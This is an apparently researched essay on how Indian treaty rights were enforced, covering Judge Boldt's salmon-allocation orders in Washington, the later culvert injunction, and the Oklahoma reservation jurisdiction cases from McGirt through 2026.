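Isaac Stevens, the governor of Washington Territory, made treaties with the tribes in 1854 and 1855. The tribes gave up most of their land. They kept small reservations and the right to take fish at all their "usual and accustomed" places, many of them outside the reservations, "in common with" the citizens of the territory.

Nobody had to decide what those words meant while settlers were few and salmon were plentiful. By the middle of the twentieth century, a large commercial fleet was catching most of the fish in salt water, before they reached the bays and rivers where most Indians fished. The state argued that the treaties gave Indians the same chance to fish as everyone else, under the same state rules. The tribes answered that they had given up their land for more than that. James Waldo, a federal lawyer who worked on the case, told a U.S. Commission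 on Civil Rights hearing in Seattle in August 1978 that the federal government had let the state's view stand for more than 80 years (hearing transcript, *American Indian Fishing Rights in the State of Washington*).

Boldt agreed with the tribes. He read "in common with" as a promise to split the fish equally between treaty fishers as a group and everyone else, however few the treaty fishers were. For each run of salmon, biologists estimate how many fish must escape the nets to spawn, and the rest are harvestable. Boldt held that treaty fishers were entitled to the opportunity to take up to half of the harvestable fish that would reach their usual places. Fish they caught on their reservations or needed for food and ceremonies did not count toward that half. The state could restrict treaty fishing outside the reservations only as far as conservation required.

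To give the tribes that opportunity, Boldt ordered the state to make "significant reductions" in other people's fishing. The order named the state and its fisheries and game departments, but commercial fishermen, including about 2,700 who used nets, had to stop fishing even though they were not parties to the case. This required the fisheries department to write rules for them, its patrol officers to cite violators, county prosecutors to bring charges and state judges to convict. If any of these people refused, the fishing would continue. The tribes also had little time to complain, since a run passes within weeks.

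### The first season

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *United States v. State of Washington* (1978) collects the orders that Boldt issued after the trial. In the first, from September 1974, he reviewed that year's catch through August. Indian fishers had caught 89,402 salmon, while non-Indian commercial fishermen had caught 3,628,513. The tribes' share of the commercial catch was 2.4%, or 2.0% with sport fishing included. Excluding one January fishery, they had caught fewer salmon of every species than in 1973, when their share was 3.5%. The count stopped before the autumn runs, so their final share for the year may have been higher, but they were still far short of half.

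The fisheries department wrote rules to cut back non-Indian fishing, but three groups of fishermen persuaded judges of the Thurston County Superior Court to block them. Neither the tribes nor the United States was a party to those cases, and the judges heard no witnesses.

A federal statute generally forbids federal courts to halt proceedings in state courts, except when a federal court needs to protect its own judgments. Boldt applied this exception to only one of the three injunctions. He let stand the injunctions on sport fishermen's daily salmon limit and on line fishing near the ocean shore, because the tribes had not shown that many of the fish involved would reach them. The third injunction protected the net fleet in Puget Sound, the inland sea through which salmon pass on their way to the tribes' rivers. Boldt prohibited the Superior Court from enforcing it and told state officials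 not to obey it.

The fisheries department opposed this order, although the order upheld the department's own rules. Boldt called the department's position "anomalous" and said the reasons for it were not clear to him, but he described the state judges' conduct as beyond criticism.

### How the state stopped enforcing the ruling

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed Boldt's ruling in 1975, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in early 1976, which should have ended the argument over what the treaties meant. Waldo took over the federal side of the case in June 1976 and was in court 29 times by November, sometimes on weekends. He came to believe that the various fishing groups were using the lawsuits to establish their claims on the fish and had little intention of accepting whatever a court decided.

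In 1977 Washington's Supreme Court made enforcement much harder. In two cases against Donald Moos, a former director of fisheries, the court held that state law allowed the director to restrict commercial fishing only for conservation. He could not "allocate fish to treaty Indians or to non-Indians", because all fishermen in a class had to have an equal opportunity and treaty Indians were not a separate class. The judges did not formally order the director to comply. They wrote that they had "full confidence that the director will abide by our decision", and the new director, Gordon Sandison, said he felt bound by it. The legislature refused to give him the authority he lacked.

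Sandison was therefore under a federal judge's order to reserve fish for the tribes, while the state supreme court had ruled that he had no power to do so. John Merkel, the US attorney in Seattle, thought this was a legitimate legal position and that a higher court would eventually have to resolve the conflict. State lawyers pointed out that they had asked the US Supreme Court to review the *Moos* decisions. The conflict was real, but it does not explain everything the department did that summer.

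Around 1 June 1977, the department closed Lake Washington, beside Seattle, to treaty fishing for sockeye salmon because it expected too few fish to spawn. In mid-July it found a surplus of 44,000 fish and opened the lake to sport fishing. It refused to reopen the tribes' fishery, then relented a week later, after the tribes had obtained a court date. By then the surplus had grown to 61,000. Under a restraining order from Boldt, the Muckleshoot and Suquamish tribes opened their own fishery for half the surplus, 30,500 fish, and closed it once their members had caught that many.

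In September 1977, Boldt found that enforcement against the net fleet had failed at each stage. Large numbers of fishermen openly broke the rules that protected the tribes' share. Patrol officers ignored many of the violations and had issued no citations for them in the 1977 season. Some county prosecutors would not take the cases. When prosecutors did bring charges, state judges often dismissed them, ruling that the department had no authority to make such rules, and the *Moos* decisions appeared to approve of this practice. By the court's later count, fishermen took more than 135,000 fish illegally in 1976 and more than 183,000 in 1977.

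Winfield Miller, the department's chief of enforcement, gave the Commission on Civil Rights a slightly more favourable account. His officers made four or five arrests a year for netting in a closed season before Boldt's ruling, and more than 200 a year after it, until state courts stopped convicting. About half of those arrested after the ruling were Indians. The legislature had turned down the department's request for more officers. But when the Commission asked what the department had done to enforce treaty rights, Miller replied, "we do not have the authority." Officers still enforced closures for conservation. Most people who broke these closures in 1977 were non-Indians, but the state cited over 100 treaty Indians.

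Even Waldo, whose job had been to enforce the ruling against the non-Indian fishermen, found their grievance persuasive. Many had asked officials years earlier what the Indian treaties meant and had been told that they meant nothing. The federal government had also offered cheap loans for fishing boats when the aircraft maker Boeing laid off its workers. As Waldo summarized it, one generation of fishermen was bearing the burden of a land bargain that had benefited everybody. That is a good argument for compensating the fishermen but a weaker one for leaving the tribes without their fish. Boldt held that the hardship had no legal weight because the court had already decided whose fish they were.

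### August to October 1977

Boldt had tried to work through the state for more than three years. In late summer 1977, he began replacing it one function at a time.

Boldt first took over the allocation of fish. In orders of 10 and 31 August, he set the tribes' share of each Puget Sound run, using estimates that both sides' biologists had agreed on. He placed the tribes' portion under the court's jurisdiction and forbade the state to regulate it. The state kept control of everyone else's portion and had to stop its fishermen from taking more than that. Boldt also instructed federal agencies to watch the fishing waters and report to him daily. He wrote that he was doing this "reluctantly, but necessarily".

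Sandison issued rules that matched the new allocation. On 24 August the Thurston County court blocked them and ordered him to write rules that would have denied the tribes their share. Boldt overrode that court on 31 August with much the same order he had used in 1974. The fisheries department again opposed an order that supported its own rules, and Boldt again called this anomalous.

These orders still relied on state officers and state courts to deal with individual fishermen. On 27 September, at the request of the United States, Boldt issued an injunction that did not depend on state officers or courts.

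He issued a federal order closing Puget Sound, Grays Harbor (a bay on the Pacific coast) and their rivers to all net fishing for salmon, except at times and places that state, tribal or federal rules opened in line with his orders. Previously, these waters had been open unless the state closed them, and a state judge could cancel the closure.

Every non-treaty fisherman had to check a free telephone hotline for whether the area was open before putting out a net. The state had to run the line around the clock and send the court a transcript of each day's messages. The hotline kept fishermen informed when openings changed at short notice, and made it harder for them to claim they did not know an area was closed. The court later observed that a fisherman who wanted to respect the tribes' share could not do so unless some government told him when to stop.

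The injunction bound individual fishermen, although they had never been parties to the case. A court order normally binds only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly help them. Boldt gave two main reasons for going further. First, fishermen who knew of his orders were deliberately breaking them, and nobody could identify in advance which of thousands would do so next. Second, the state had represented its citizens' interest in the fish throughout the lawsuit, so its defeat bound them too. To notify the fishermen, he ordered the state to send each licensed net fisherman a copy of the injunction by certified mail. The Coast Guard, the National Marine Fisheries Service (the federal agency for ocean fisheries) and the US marshals could also deliver copies.

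Finally, Boldt directed both the state and the United States to cite violators to appear in federal court and explain why he should not hold them in contempt. A fisherman who ignored the closure was now disobeying a federal judge as well as breaking a state fishing rule. The contempt case could go ahead even if the county prosecutor and the state judge were unwilling to handle it.

On 4 October the state court tried again, ordering Sandison to lift the limits on commercial fishing in Grays Harbor, except those needed for conservation, and to announce the change on the hot-line. Fishermen who called the number Boldt had given them would then have heard that they could fish. Boldt blocked the order on 17 October.

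### Federal officers on the water

The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the fishermen in 1978. The court wrote that, apart from some school desegregation cases, Boldt had faced the "most concerted official and private efforts to frustrate a decree" of a federal court in that century.

In June 1978, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington replaced the injunction with a stronger one. State officers had not helped serve the first injunction or cite anyone under it, so Judge Boldt now planned for an enforcement group under federal leadership. The National Marine Fisheries Service took over the hot-line, which each fisherman had to have checked within the previous 24 hours. Federal officers could stop and board fishing vessels, photograph the crew, inspect the catch, and arrest any fisherman who would not identify himself. Before Boldt signed the order, marshals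 had delivered notice of the hearing to about 2,445 of the 2,700 net fishermen and invited them to come and object.

It is hard to tell how many more fish the tribes caught as a result, because officials who testified that August gave very different figures. Merkel mentioned in passing that the tribes were getting about 15% because of the enforcement problem. Frank Haw, the deputy director of the state fisheries department, claimed that in 1977 treaty fishers had taken about half of the chum salmon that came from Puget Sound, and nearly half of the coho and chinook. Both could be roughly right, because Haw's figures left out the valuable sockeye and pink salmon bound for the Fraser River in Canada. He admitted that the tribes caught rather few of these, which he blamed partly on their shortage of boats.

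Dale Johnson, chairman of the Makah, a tribe at the northwestern tip of the state, testified that the tribe had caught about 17,000 sockeye the year before, about 14,000 of them on days reserved for treaty fishers. On other days, the larger fleet crowded the Makah out of the best fishing spots.

Ralph Larson, the director of the state game department, said that treaty fishers took about 70% of the catch of steelhead, a sea-going trout that anglers prize. His figure included fish caught on reservations. The tribes netted steelhead in salt water and the lower rivers, before the fish reached the anglers upstream. But the non-Indian fleet usually got to salmon before the tribes did, so Boldt's salmon orders required thousands of people to leave fish for others to catch later. Enforcing that would have been difficult even with a willing state government.

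The state and the tribes did cooperate at some levels. On 31 August 1977, the day he took over the allocation, Boldt also adopted a five-year salmon plan on which state and tribal biologists had largely agreed. If either side fell short of its share of a run, it would make up the difference from later runs, over as long as five years. When the biologists disagreed, they took the dispute to Richard Whitney, a University of Washington professor who advised the court. Haw, whose department had fought many of Boldt's orders, said this system worked quite well.

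### The federal government as plaintiff and mediator

While the Justice Department was asking Boldt for stronger orders, the Carter administration was looking for a settlement that would replace part of his ruling. In 1977 it created a task force from the Justice, Interior and Commerce departments. Merkel sat on the task force's three-member regional team, although his office was responsible for enforcing the ruling. Waldo left the lawsuit to become the team's chief negotiator.

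According to James Heckman, who directed the tribes' Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, a senior Interior Department lawyer assured the tribes at the start that they would not be bargaining away anything the ruling guaranteed. The tribes cooperated until August 1977. Then, during the argument over that year's coho, the US attorney told Boldt that he had instructions from Washington, D.C., to request 45% for the tribes instead of half. Mason Morisset, a lawyer for several tribes, called it "a classic stab in the back". The only written explanation Morisset ever saw was a telegram about cooling passions and giving some Puget Sound fishermen economic relief.

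Boldt set the tribes' share of that year's coho at 45% but said he was not changing the ruling itself. He cited circumstances specific to that year's runs. Tribes in northern Puget Sound had already benefited from unusually large sockeye and pink runs, so the federal request may not have been his only reason.

The team's final plan, published in June 1978, proposed hatcheries and habitat work meant to double the salmon catch. In exchange, most tribes would give up commercial steelhead fishing. Tribal governments would also lose control over their members' fishing at the usual and accustomed places, and keep it only in small zones near the reservations. The Makah's zone would be one bay, perhaps a couple of miles across. If the state broke the agreement, the tribes would first have to go to a new review board, and Morisset complained that they would have to prove the state's misconduct again.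 He thought the plan abrogated the treaties. The state and the fishing groups also disliked the plan, and nobody accepted it.

Frankie Freeman, one of the civil rights commissioners at the hearing, objected that the tribes had won in court and the government had a duty to enforce their rights. She thought that responding to disobedience by inviting the winners to bargain would set a dangerous precedent for other minorities. Merkel answered that both sides had been free to refuse and had refused, so nobody had lost any rights. His colleague Dayton Alverson, a fisheries scientist, added that much of the public had never accepted the ruling. He said the alternative to bargaining was a very large enforcement effort, and he feared even greater social conflict.

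The plan took nothing from the tribes without their consent, as Merkel said, but the tribes were not bargaining on equal terms. Heckman testified that Waldo and other federal representatives had warned them to consider a smaller share, because otherwise massive illegal fishing would leave them with even fewer fish. The tribes sometimes took this as a threat. It may have been an honest prediction, but it came from the government that was supposed to stop the illegal fishing.

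The agencies with boats also needed persuading. Morisset said that the Commerce Department, which includes the National Marine Fisheries Service, at first could not see why it had any role, and that getting any federal enforcement in 1977 took many calls and letters. Members of Congress were also pressing against enforcement. In March 1978 Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, who chaired the committee that controls federal spending, asked the Interior Department to justify in detail what it was spending on the case. Morisset saw this as a threat to the department's budget. He was an advocate for the tribes, and senators do ask agencies about their spending, but an official reading such a letter would probably have seen it the same way.

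### The Supreme Court in 1979

By 1978 the state supreme court and a federal appeals court were giving the same officials opposite instructions, and the US Supreme Court, which had declined to hear the original case, agreed to review the dispute. On 2 July 1979 it ruled for the tribes, six to three, in *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association*.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the treaties secured a share of the fish rather than just a chance to compete for them. He accepted half as the starting point but treated it as a maximum. Up to that limit, the tribes were entitled to as much as they needed for a "moderate living", so a court could reduce the share of a tribe that needed less. Fish that treaty fishers caught on their reservations or for food and ceremonies also counted towards the tribes' half, which was a change from Boldt's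 ruling. The three dissenters thought the treaties guaranteed access to the fishing places but no particular share of the catch.

Stevens wrote that state law could not excuse the state's agencies from obeying the federal decree, so they could no longer rely on the *Moos* decisions. A federal court could order the agencies to prepare rules that carried out the treaties, even if state law gave them no power to do so. He doubted that it could also make them issue those rules as state law. But the judge could avoid that question by "assuming direct supervision of the fisheries" if the state's resistance continued, and could use federal law enforcement officers for this.

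This essentially endorsed what Boldt had done in 1977. It also meant that if the state kept resisting, it would lose control of the fishery and still not keep the fish for its own fishermen. The state's attorney general had told the justices that its officials would comply once they had a definitive answer, and for the most part they did. Over the next few years the state and the tribes moved from litigation to joint management, and they still negotiate each year's salmon seasons.

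The tribes' share of the catch rose to 49% by 1984, according to the usually quoted figure. The increase depended on the tribes acquiring boats and gear as well as on enforcement, but the boats would have been of little use if the non-tribal fleet had kept taking the fish first. Opponents turned to politics, and in November 1984 Washington's voters narrowly approved an initiative against special fishing rights for Indians. It had no effect on the treaties, which a state cannot change. Congress could have overridden them, as Merkel had predicted it might have to, but did not.

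### The culverts

The tribes' half of the salmon shrank as the total number of fish fell. Dams, logging, farms and cities had damaged the rivers where salmon spawn, and in 1999 the federal government listed Puget Sound chinook as a threatened species. The tribes' lawyers had expected something like this, and from the beginning the case had a second phase about whether the treaties also required the state to protect the fish's habitat. A federal judge ruled in 1980 that they did, but in 1985 the Ninth Circuit set that decision aside as too general and asked for a dispute with concrete facts.

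In 2001, 21 tribes asked the court to make the state repair or replace culverts under its roads that blocked salmon, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's page *Federal court injunction for fish passage*. Culverts are pipes that carry streams under roads, and salmon cannot get through to spawn if a pipe is too steep or too narrow, or if its end hangs above the stream. Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled for the tribes in 2007 and issued a permanent injunction in March 2013. It required the department, by 2030, to replace enough of the culverts that each blocked at least 200 metres of upstream habitat to reopen 90% of the habitat they blocked.

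The Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction. In June 2018 the Supreme Court split four to four, with Justice Anthony Kennedy recused because he had taken part in an earlier stage of the case as an appeals judge. The tie left the Ninth Circuit's decision in force, so the tribes kept their injunction, but it set no national precedent that treaties protect habitat.

The main obstacle to this order has been money. Nobody has resisted it in the manner of the 1970s. The Columbian's *Washington has scores of culverts to overhaul* reported in 2015 that the state expected to spend $2.4 billion on more than 825 culverts, or about $310 million in every two-year budget, while the transportation bill before the legislature offered $300 million over 16 years. By June 2021, according to The Columbian's *Huge spike in costs to help salmon could derail WA transportation budget*, the department had dealt with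 only 86 of the more than 400 culverts it needed to finish by 2030. In 2022 the legislature provided $2.4 billion for the work.

Construction then went much faster, but costs also rose sharply. The department usually replaces a culvert with a bridge and rebuilds the streambed, which is very expensive under a large highway. The Seattle Times investigation *Removing Washington salmon barriers surges to $1M a day, but results are murky* (2024) reported that the estimated total cost had doubled, to as much as $7.8 billion. WSDOT's *Statewide Culvert Remediation Plan Update* (2024) said that the department had reopened half of the blocked habitat and had enough money to pass 70%. Getting from there to 90% would cost another $3.5 billion to $4 billion, presumably because the department left many of the hardest sites until the end.

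The investigation also questioned how much the work helped the fish. At Sunset Creek, salmon that got past the state's new crossing would reach a pile of boulders and scrap metal a third of a mile upstream, and then two pipes hanging five feet above the streambed. The injunction covers only the state's own culverts, so the department could comply without checking whether fish could get any farther. Washington has at least 18,000 culverts that block fish, and most belong to counties, cities, private landowners and others not bound by the order.

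This only partly resembles narrow compliance, because the department is doing expensive work that the court ordered and cannot simply rebuild a county's road. In its reply to the criticism, WSDOT (2024) said that it was often the first to repair a stream and was one part of a larger effort. Someone has to go first, and a city has little reason to fix a pipe upstream of a state culvert that no salmon can pass. But the tribes went to court for fish, and miles of reopened stream are only an indirect measure of how many fish there are.

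The Spokesman-Review reports that the state says it cannot meet the 2030 deadline despite nearly $4 billion in funding, and that the department has asked the legislature for $5 billion more, partly for blocked culverts discovered since the injunction. The state and the tribes headed for mediation. Marko Liias, who chairs the state senate's transportation committee, accepted in The Daily World's *Costly salmon recovery effort heads toward mediation* that the state would have to pay and said that the question was "how quickly". If the state had to finish soon, he warned, it could afford little besides the culverts, and other transport projects also matter to the tribes. He expected the mediation to cover the date for reaching 90% and the pace of work on the newly discovered culverts.

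By June 2025 the department had corrected 176 culverts and improved access to about 655 miles of potential habitat, according to its report to the legislature that autumn (WSDOT, 2025). No later count had appeared by December 2026. The total required, as of 2023, was about 427. The department had finished roughly 30 a year since then, but from mid-2025 it would have needed to finish about 50 a year to be done by 2030.

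The methods Boldt used in 1977 would be of limited use against this kind of delay. He could close the water by order and send federal officers to keep boats off it, but building several hundred bridges takes money from the legislature and years of construction. Martinez could still fine the state or hold its officials in contempt to put pressure on the legislature, though fines would also take money from the budget that pays for the bridges. The injunction has no end date. Even after the state reaches 90%, it will have to keep its culverts passable and repair new barriers as it finds them.

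## McGirt v. Oklahoma and the reservations of eastern Oklahoma

In July 2020 the United States Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in eastern Oklahoma. The reservation covers about three million acres, including most of the city of Tulsa, and Oklahoma had governed the area as its own since becoming a state in 1907. Oklahoma's judges obeyed the ruling, unlike Georgia's judges in 1832. By the end of 2021 they had also recognised the reservations of the Cherokee and other nations whose ancestors the federal government had removed from the Southeast.

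To carry out the ruling, the state had to stop prosecuting Indians on the reservations, and federal and tribal prosecutors, courts and police had to take over. At first they could not handle all the cases. Oklahoma cited the backlog when it asked the Supreme Court to restore its power to prosecute, and in 2022 the Court restored part of that power.

### Why the reservation still existed

In 1997 an Oklahoma court convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexual crimes against his wife's four-year-old granddaughter and sentenced him to 1,000 years plus life. He later argued that the state had no power to try him. The Major Crimes Act of 1885 gives the federal government, rather than the state, the power to prosecute Indians for certain serious crimes in "Indian country", which includes all land inside a reservation, whoever owns it. Nobody disputed that McGirt's crimes took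 place within the old boundaries of the Muscogee reservation, so the case depended on whether Congress had abolished the reservation.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) began with the treaties between the United States and the Muscogee. In 1832 and 1833 the Muscogee gave up all their land east of the Mississippi. In return the United States promised them a "permanent home" in the West, where no state would ever make laws for them. In 1866 the United States bought part of that land for 30 cents an acre and promised to set the rest apart for them forever.

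Oklahoma replied that Congress had ended the reservation around 1900. Congress abolished the Muscogee courts in 1898, and in 1901 it divided the land into 160-acre plots for individual members, who later sold many of them to outsiders. It also planned to dissolve the tribal government in 1906 but eventually kept it in a weaker form.

Gorsuch agreed that Congress had broken many promises in these laws, but he found none that ended the reservation. Congress knew how to write such a law and had done so in 1904, when it expressly abolished the reservation lines of two other Oklahoma nations, the Ponca and the Otoe. Dividing the land did not end the reservation, because a reservation is an area of government and people of any background can own land inside it. For the same reason, the ruling did not take anyone's house or farm.

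Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, objected that the majority had examined each statute in isolation. He would have read the statutes together and considered how people understood them at the time and for a century afterwards. He warned that the Court's reasoning would apply to 19 million acres with 1.8 million residents, at most 15% of them Indian, and could undo decades of convictions.

Roberts had a good argument about what Congress expected, since Gorsuch accepted that legislators of the period thought reservations would soon disappear. Gorsuch answered that Congress had never enacted that expectation. He also refused to treat Oklahoma's long practice of trying Indians as evidence of what the law meant, writing that unlawful acts, however long a state kept them up, "are never enough to amend the law".

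### Congress's power to break a treaty

The Muscogee won because Congress had not abolished their reservation, but Congress could still do so. The Supreme Court had upheld that power in 1903, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had provided that nobody could take more of their reservation, in what is now southwestern Oklahoma, unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1900 Congress opened the reservation to settlers under an agreement that had too few signatures. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the Secretary of the Interior. The Court held that Congress may break an Indian treaty by passing a statute, and that judges must presume Congress acted in good faith. In a 1980 case about the Black Hills, the Court held that the government owed compensation for treaty land that Congress had taken, but the ruling did not return the land.

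Later cases required Congress to make its intention clear, and this requirement decided *McGirt*. Gorsuch gave two main reasons for it. First, if a state could end a reservation by ignoring it, tribal rights would depend on "the very neighbors who might be least inclined to respect them". Second, if judges inferred that a reservation had lapsed, they would spare legislators the embarrassment of voting to end it. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that judges as well as Congress had broken promises to Indian nations.

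The condition is valuable because the reservation continues until Congress passes a law to end it, and passing a law is hard. But an ordinary statute is enough, so a treaty right in the United States is not much safer from the national legislature than a right in a country without a binding constitution.

### Handing over the cases

The Supreme Court's order covered only McGirt's own conviction, and a federal jury convicted him again that November. Oklahoma's highest criminal court, the Court of Criminal Appeals, applied the reasoning to other defendants. In 2021 it recognised the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations as well.

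Criminal defendants in effect enforced *McGirt* for the Muscogee, who did not have to ask anyone to send marshals. A court cannot validly convict a person it has no power to try, so every Indian whom the state charged with a crime on the reservation had a reason to invoke the ruling. This worked only because state judges were willing to release people whom state prosecutors had convicted, whereas Georgia hanged Corn Tassel in 1830 even though he had a similar argument.

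In August 2021 the same state court also limited the damage that Roberts had predicted, holding that *McGirt* did not apply to convictions already final when the Supreme Court decided the case. Most people serving old sentences stayed in state prison.

New cases were a bigger problem. The state expected to hand over more than 18,000 cases a year, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that federal prosecutions rose by 400% between 2020 and 2021. But at the end of the 2021 fiscal year, federal prosecutors were opening only 22% of the felony cases police referred to them in the Eastern District of Oklahoma, and 31% in the Northern District. The Justice Department admitted that many people might escape punishment because it lacked resources.

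Some of the cases that federal prosecutors declined could go to tribal courts, so these percentages overstate how many suspects went free. But since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, tribal courts have generally been unable to try non-Indians. They can usually imprison an Indian for no more than a year for a single offence, or three years if the court meets extra standards, such as providing the defendant a lawyer.

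The nations expanded their courts and police forces to take on the work. Orr (2026), in *Choctaw Nation expands judicial system, law enforcement post-McGirt decision*, described the Choctaw Nation's expansion, and KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) reported a 1,000% increase in its court caseload. Tribal and local police forces also authorised each other's officers to make arrests, so an officer did not have to establish a suspect's ancestry at the roadside. Many towns arranged for their police to ticket tribal citizens under tribal law, and the nation returned most of the fine to the town.

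### The governor's campaign and the public safety argument

Governor Kevin Stitt, a Cherokee citizen, campaigned against *McGirt*. He argued that Oklahomans should not face different laws according to their race, though in US law the difference depends mainly on membership of a recognised nation. The state filed dozens of petitions asking the Supreme Court to overrule the decision. Its chances had improved in September 2020, when Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five in the majority, died and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. The Court refused to reconsider *McGirt* but agreed in January 2022 to hear a narrower question in the case of Victor Castro-Huerta.

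The facts of Castro-Huerta's case suited the state's argument. Castro-Huerta, who is not an Indian, had starved his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. She was legally blind, had cerebral palsy and weighed 19 pounds when she reached hospital. An Oklahoma court sentenced him to 35 years. After *McGirt*, the state appeals court threw out the conviction because, under precedent, only the federal government could prosecute crimes by non-Indians against Indians. He then accepted a seven-year sentence in a plea deal with federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court noted that other defendants in his position had gone free.

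Cases like this are the best support for Oklahoma's position. The nation could not try Castro-Huerta, so the victim's protection depended entirely on an overloaded federal office, while a state prosecutor with the staff and the evidence had to stand aside. Divided jurisdiction can also produce disputes unrelated to guilt. In *United States of America v. Joel Ruiz* (2026), a New Mexico case, judges of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had first ruled for a man convicted of child sexual abuse because prosecutors had not proved that he was not an Indian. The full court reversed that decision in October 2026 and put the burden on the defendant when the victim is Indian.

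The federal government and the Cherokee Nation both opposed Oklahoma in the Supreme Court, even though the state claimed that federal prosecutors were overwhelmed. Congress could have relieved the backlog by paying for more federal prosecutors or larger tribal courts. The state's complaint about federal capacity would have justified at most a temporary remedy, but Oklahoma asked for permanent power.

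### How the justices used Worcester

In June 2022 the Court ruled five to four for Oklahoma. Barrett joined the four justices who had dissented in *McGirt*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that states and the federal government can both prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on a reservation.

To reach this result, he had to deal with Marshall's opinion in *Worcester v. Georgia*, which the modern Court still relied on. In 1959 the Court relied on *Worcester* in holding that Arizona's courts could not hear a white storekeeper's suit against his Navajo customers over a debt incurred on their reservation. In *McGirt*, Gorsuch quoted Marshall's description of Indian nations as distinct political communities with exclusive authority within their boundaries.

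Kavanaugh treated this view as long out of date. Quoting a 1962 case, he wrote that the general idea drawn from *Worcester* "has yielded to closer analysis". He reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, and that the state has jurisdiction there unless a federal law removes it or exercising it would interfere with tribal self-government.

Castro-Huerta's lawyers argued that federal law had taken away the state's jurisdiction. They pointed out that in 1953 Congress had expressly given certain states power over crimes by or against Indians on reservations, which seemed unnecessary if states already had it. Kavanaugh answered that the 1953 law also covered crimes committed by Indians, so it had a purpose even if states could already prosecute non-Indians. He also saw no interference with tribal self-government, because a state prosecution of a non-Indian would not displace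 a tribal one.

That last point is persuasive on the facts of the case, but the change in the starting assumption matters more for later cases. Since *Castro-Huerta*, a tribal nation has to give a reason why a state lacks jurisdiction on its land, whereas under *Worcester* the state had to show that Congress had authorized it.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by the three other remaining members of the *McGirt* majority, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He recalled that Georgia and President Jackson had flouted *Worcester*, but that the decision came to be seen as one of the Court's "finer hours", as The New Republic quotes him. SCOTUSblog reports that he wrote, "Where this Court once stood firm, today it wilts," and compared Oklahoma with the Georgia of the 1830s.

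Kavanaugh was right that the Court had moved away from complete separation. Since 1882 it had let states prosecute reservation crimes that involved no Indians. But that exception did not establish a general rule, and the 1959 decision suggests that the Court had kept *Worcester* where Indians' own affairs were at stake. The comparison with Georgia is only partly fair. Oklahoma, like Georgia, wanted authority over land promised to Indian nations, but it obeyed the courts while asking them to reconsider.

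The two decisions left the following division of work, with some exceptions.

| Suspect | Main prosecutor after *McGirt* | Main prosecutor after *Castro-Huerta* |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Indian, with a non-Indian victim | State | State |
| Non-Indian, with an Indian victim | Federal government | Federal government or state |
| Member of the reservation's own nation | Federal government for major crimes, the nation for most others | Unchanged |
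| Indian from another nation | Federal government for major crimes, the nation for most others | Unchanged for major crimes; the state also claims the others |

### Indians from other nations

Kavanaugh had left open whether a state could prosecute Indians. Steve Kunzweiler, the district attorney for Tulsa County, began charging Indians who were not Muscogee citizens with lesser crimes on the Muscogee reservation. According to *Brief of Appellee Steve Kunzweiler* (2026), about 137,000 Indians live there, and about 46,000 of them are Muscogee. He was claiming the power to prosecute about two-thirds of the reservation's Indian population for these crimes.

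The city of Tulsa meanwhile kept prosecuting tribal citizens for traffic offences, relying on an 1898 statute that gave towns in the area power over all their inhabitants. In 2022 the city fined the governor's brother, Keith Stitt, who is also a Cherokee citizen, $250, and he appealed. In 2023 the Tenth Circuit rejected a ruling in the city's favour in a similar case brought by another driver, Justin Hooper, as Native News Online reported.

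Tulsa then won in state court with an argument based on *Castro-Huerta*. In *City of Tulsa v. O'Brien* (2024), the Court of Criminal Appeals, which had earlier put *McGirt* into effect, held that the state could prosecute Indians on the reservation of a nation to which they did not belong. The ruling restored some of the jurisdiction the state had lost.

The Justice Department responded that December, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, by suing two other district attorneys, Matthew Ballard and Carol Iski, over similar prosecutions. Both asked Judge Claire Eagan to dismiss the cases because of *O'Brien*. She refused, ruling that the state court's view did not match federal law, according to Buffalo's Fire, a Native news site. The Cherokee, Choctaw and Muscogee nations were plaintiffs in both cases and the Chickasaw in one, so the nations could continue the cases even if a new administration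 withdrew.

The Muscogee Nation itself sued Kunzweiler in 2025 and lost before another federal judge, Gregory Frizzell. In balancing the nation's interest against the public's, Frizzell gave weight to Kunzweiler's staff of about 60 assistant prosecutors and 60 support workers. According to OCPA, a conservative Oklahoma think tank, he also found that the nation had not shown it could handle many of the cases.

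On appeal, Kunzweiler argued that Indians from other nations cannot vote in Muscogee elections and so relate to the Muscogee government much as non-Indians do. He added that the nation could still bring its own charges and that the state could impose longer sentences. In his brief, he dismissed *Worcester* as a view the Supreme Court had abandoned long ago. The nation replied that authority over Indians in Indian country had always belonged to tribes unless Congress decided otherwise. One strong point in its favour was that Congress passed a law in the early 1990s recognising tribes' inherent power over "all Indians", after the Supreme Court had ruled that tribes could not prosecute Indians from other tribes. Kunzweiler answered that Congress had given tribes this power without taking any from the states.

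The text of that law supports him, since it does not mention states. But if staffing decides the balance, a nation that has only recently regained its jurisdiction will usually lose to a county that never stopped prosecuting. The Tenth Circuit heard the appeal on 17 November 2026, and the judges questioned Kunzweiler's position, judging by the headline of Pablo (2026), *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*. The case was still pending in early December. On 17 November the court also heard arguments over whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation.

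The city of Tulsa changed its position in June 2025, when, under a new mayor, it settled a separate lawsuit by agreeing to leave the prosecution of Indians on the reservation to the Muscogee Nation. City police still make the arrests. The settlement does not bind Kunzweiler, the district attorney, because he is a state officer, so he might still prosecute a Cherokee driver in Tulsa even if the city would not.

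### Taxes, hunting and pollution

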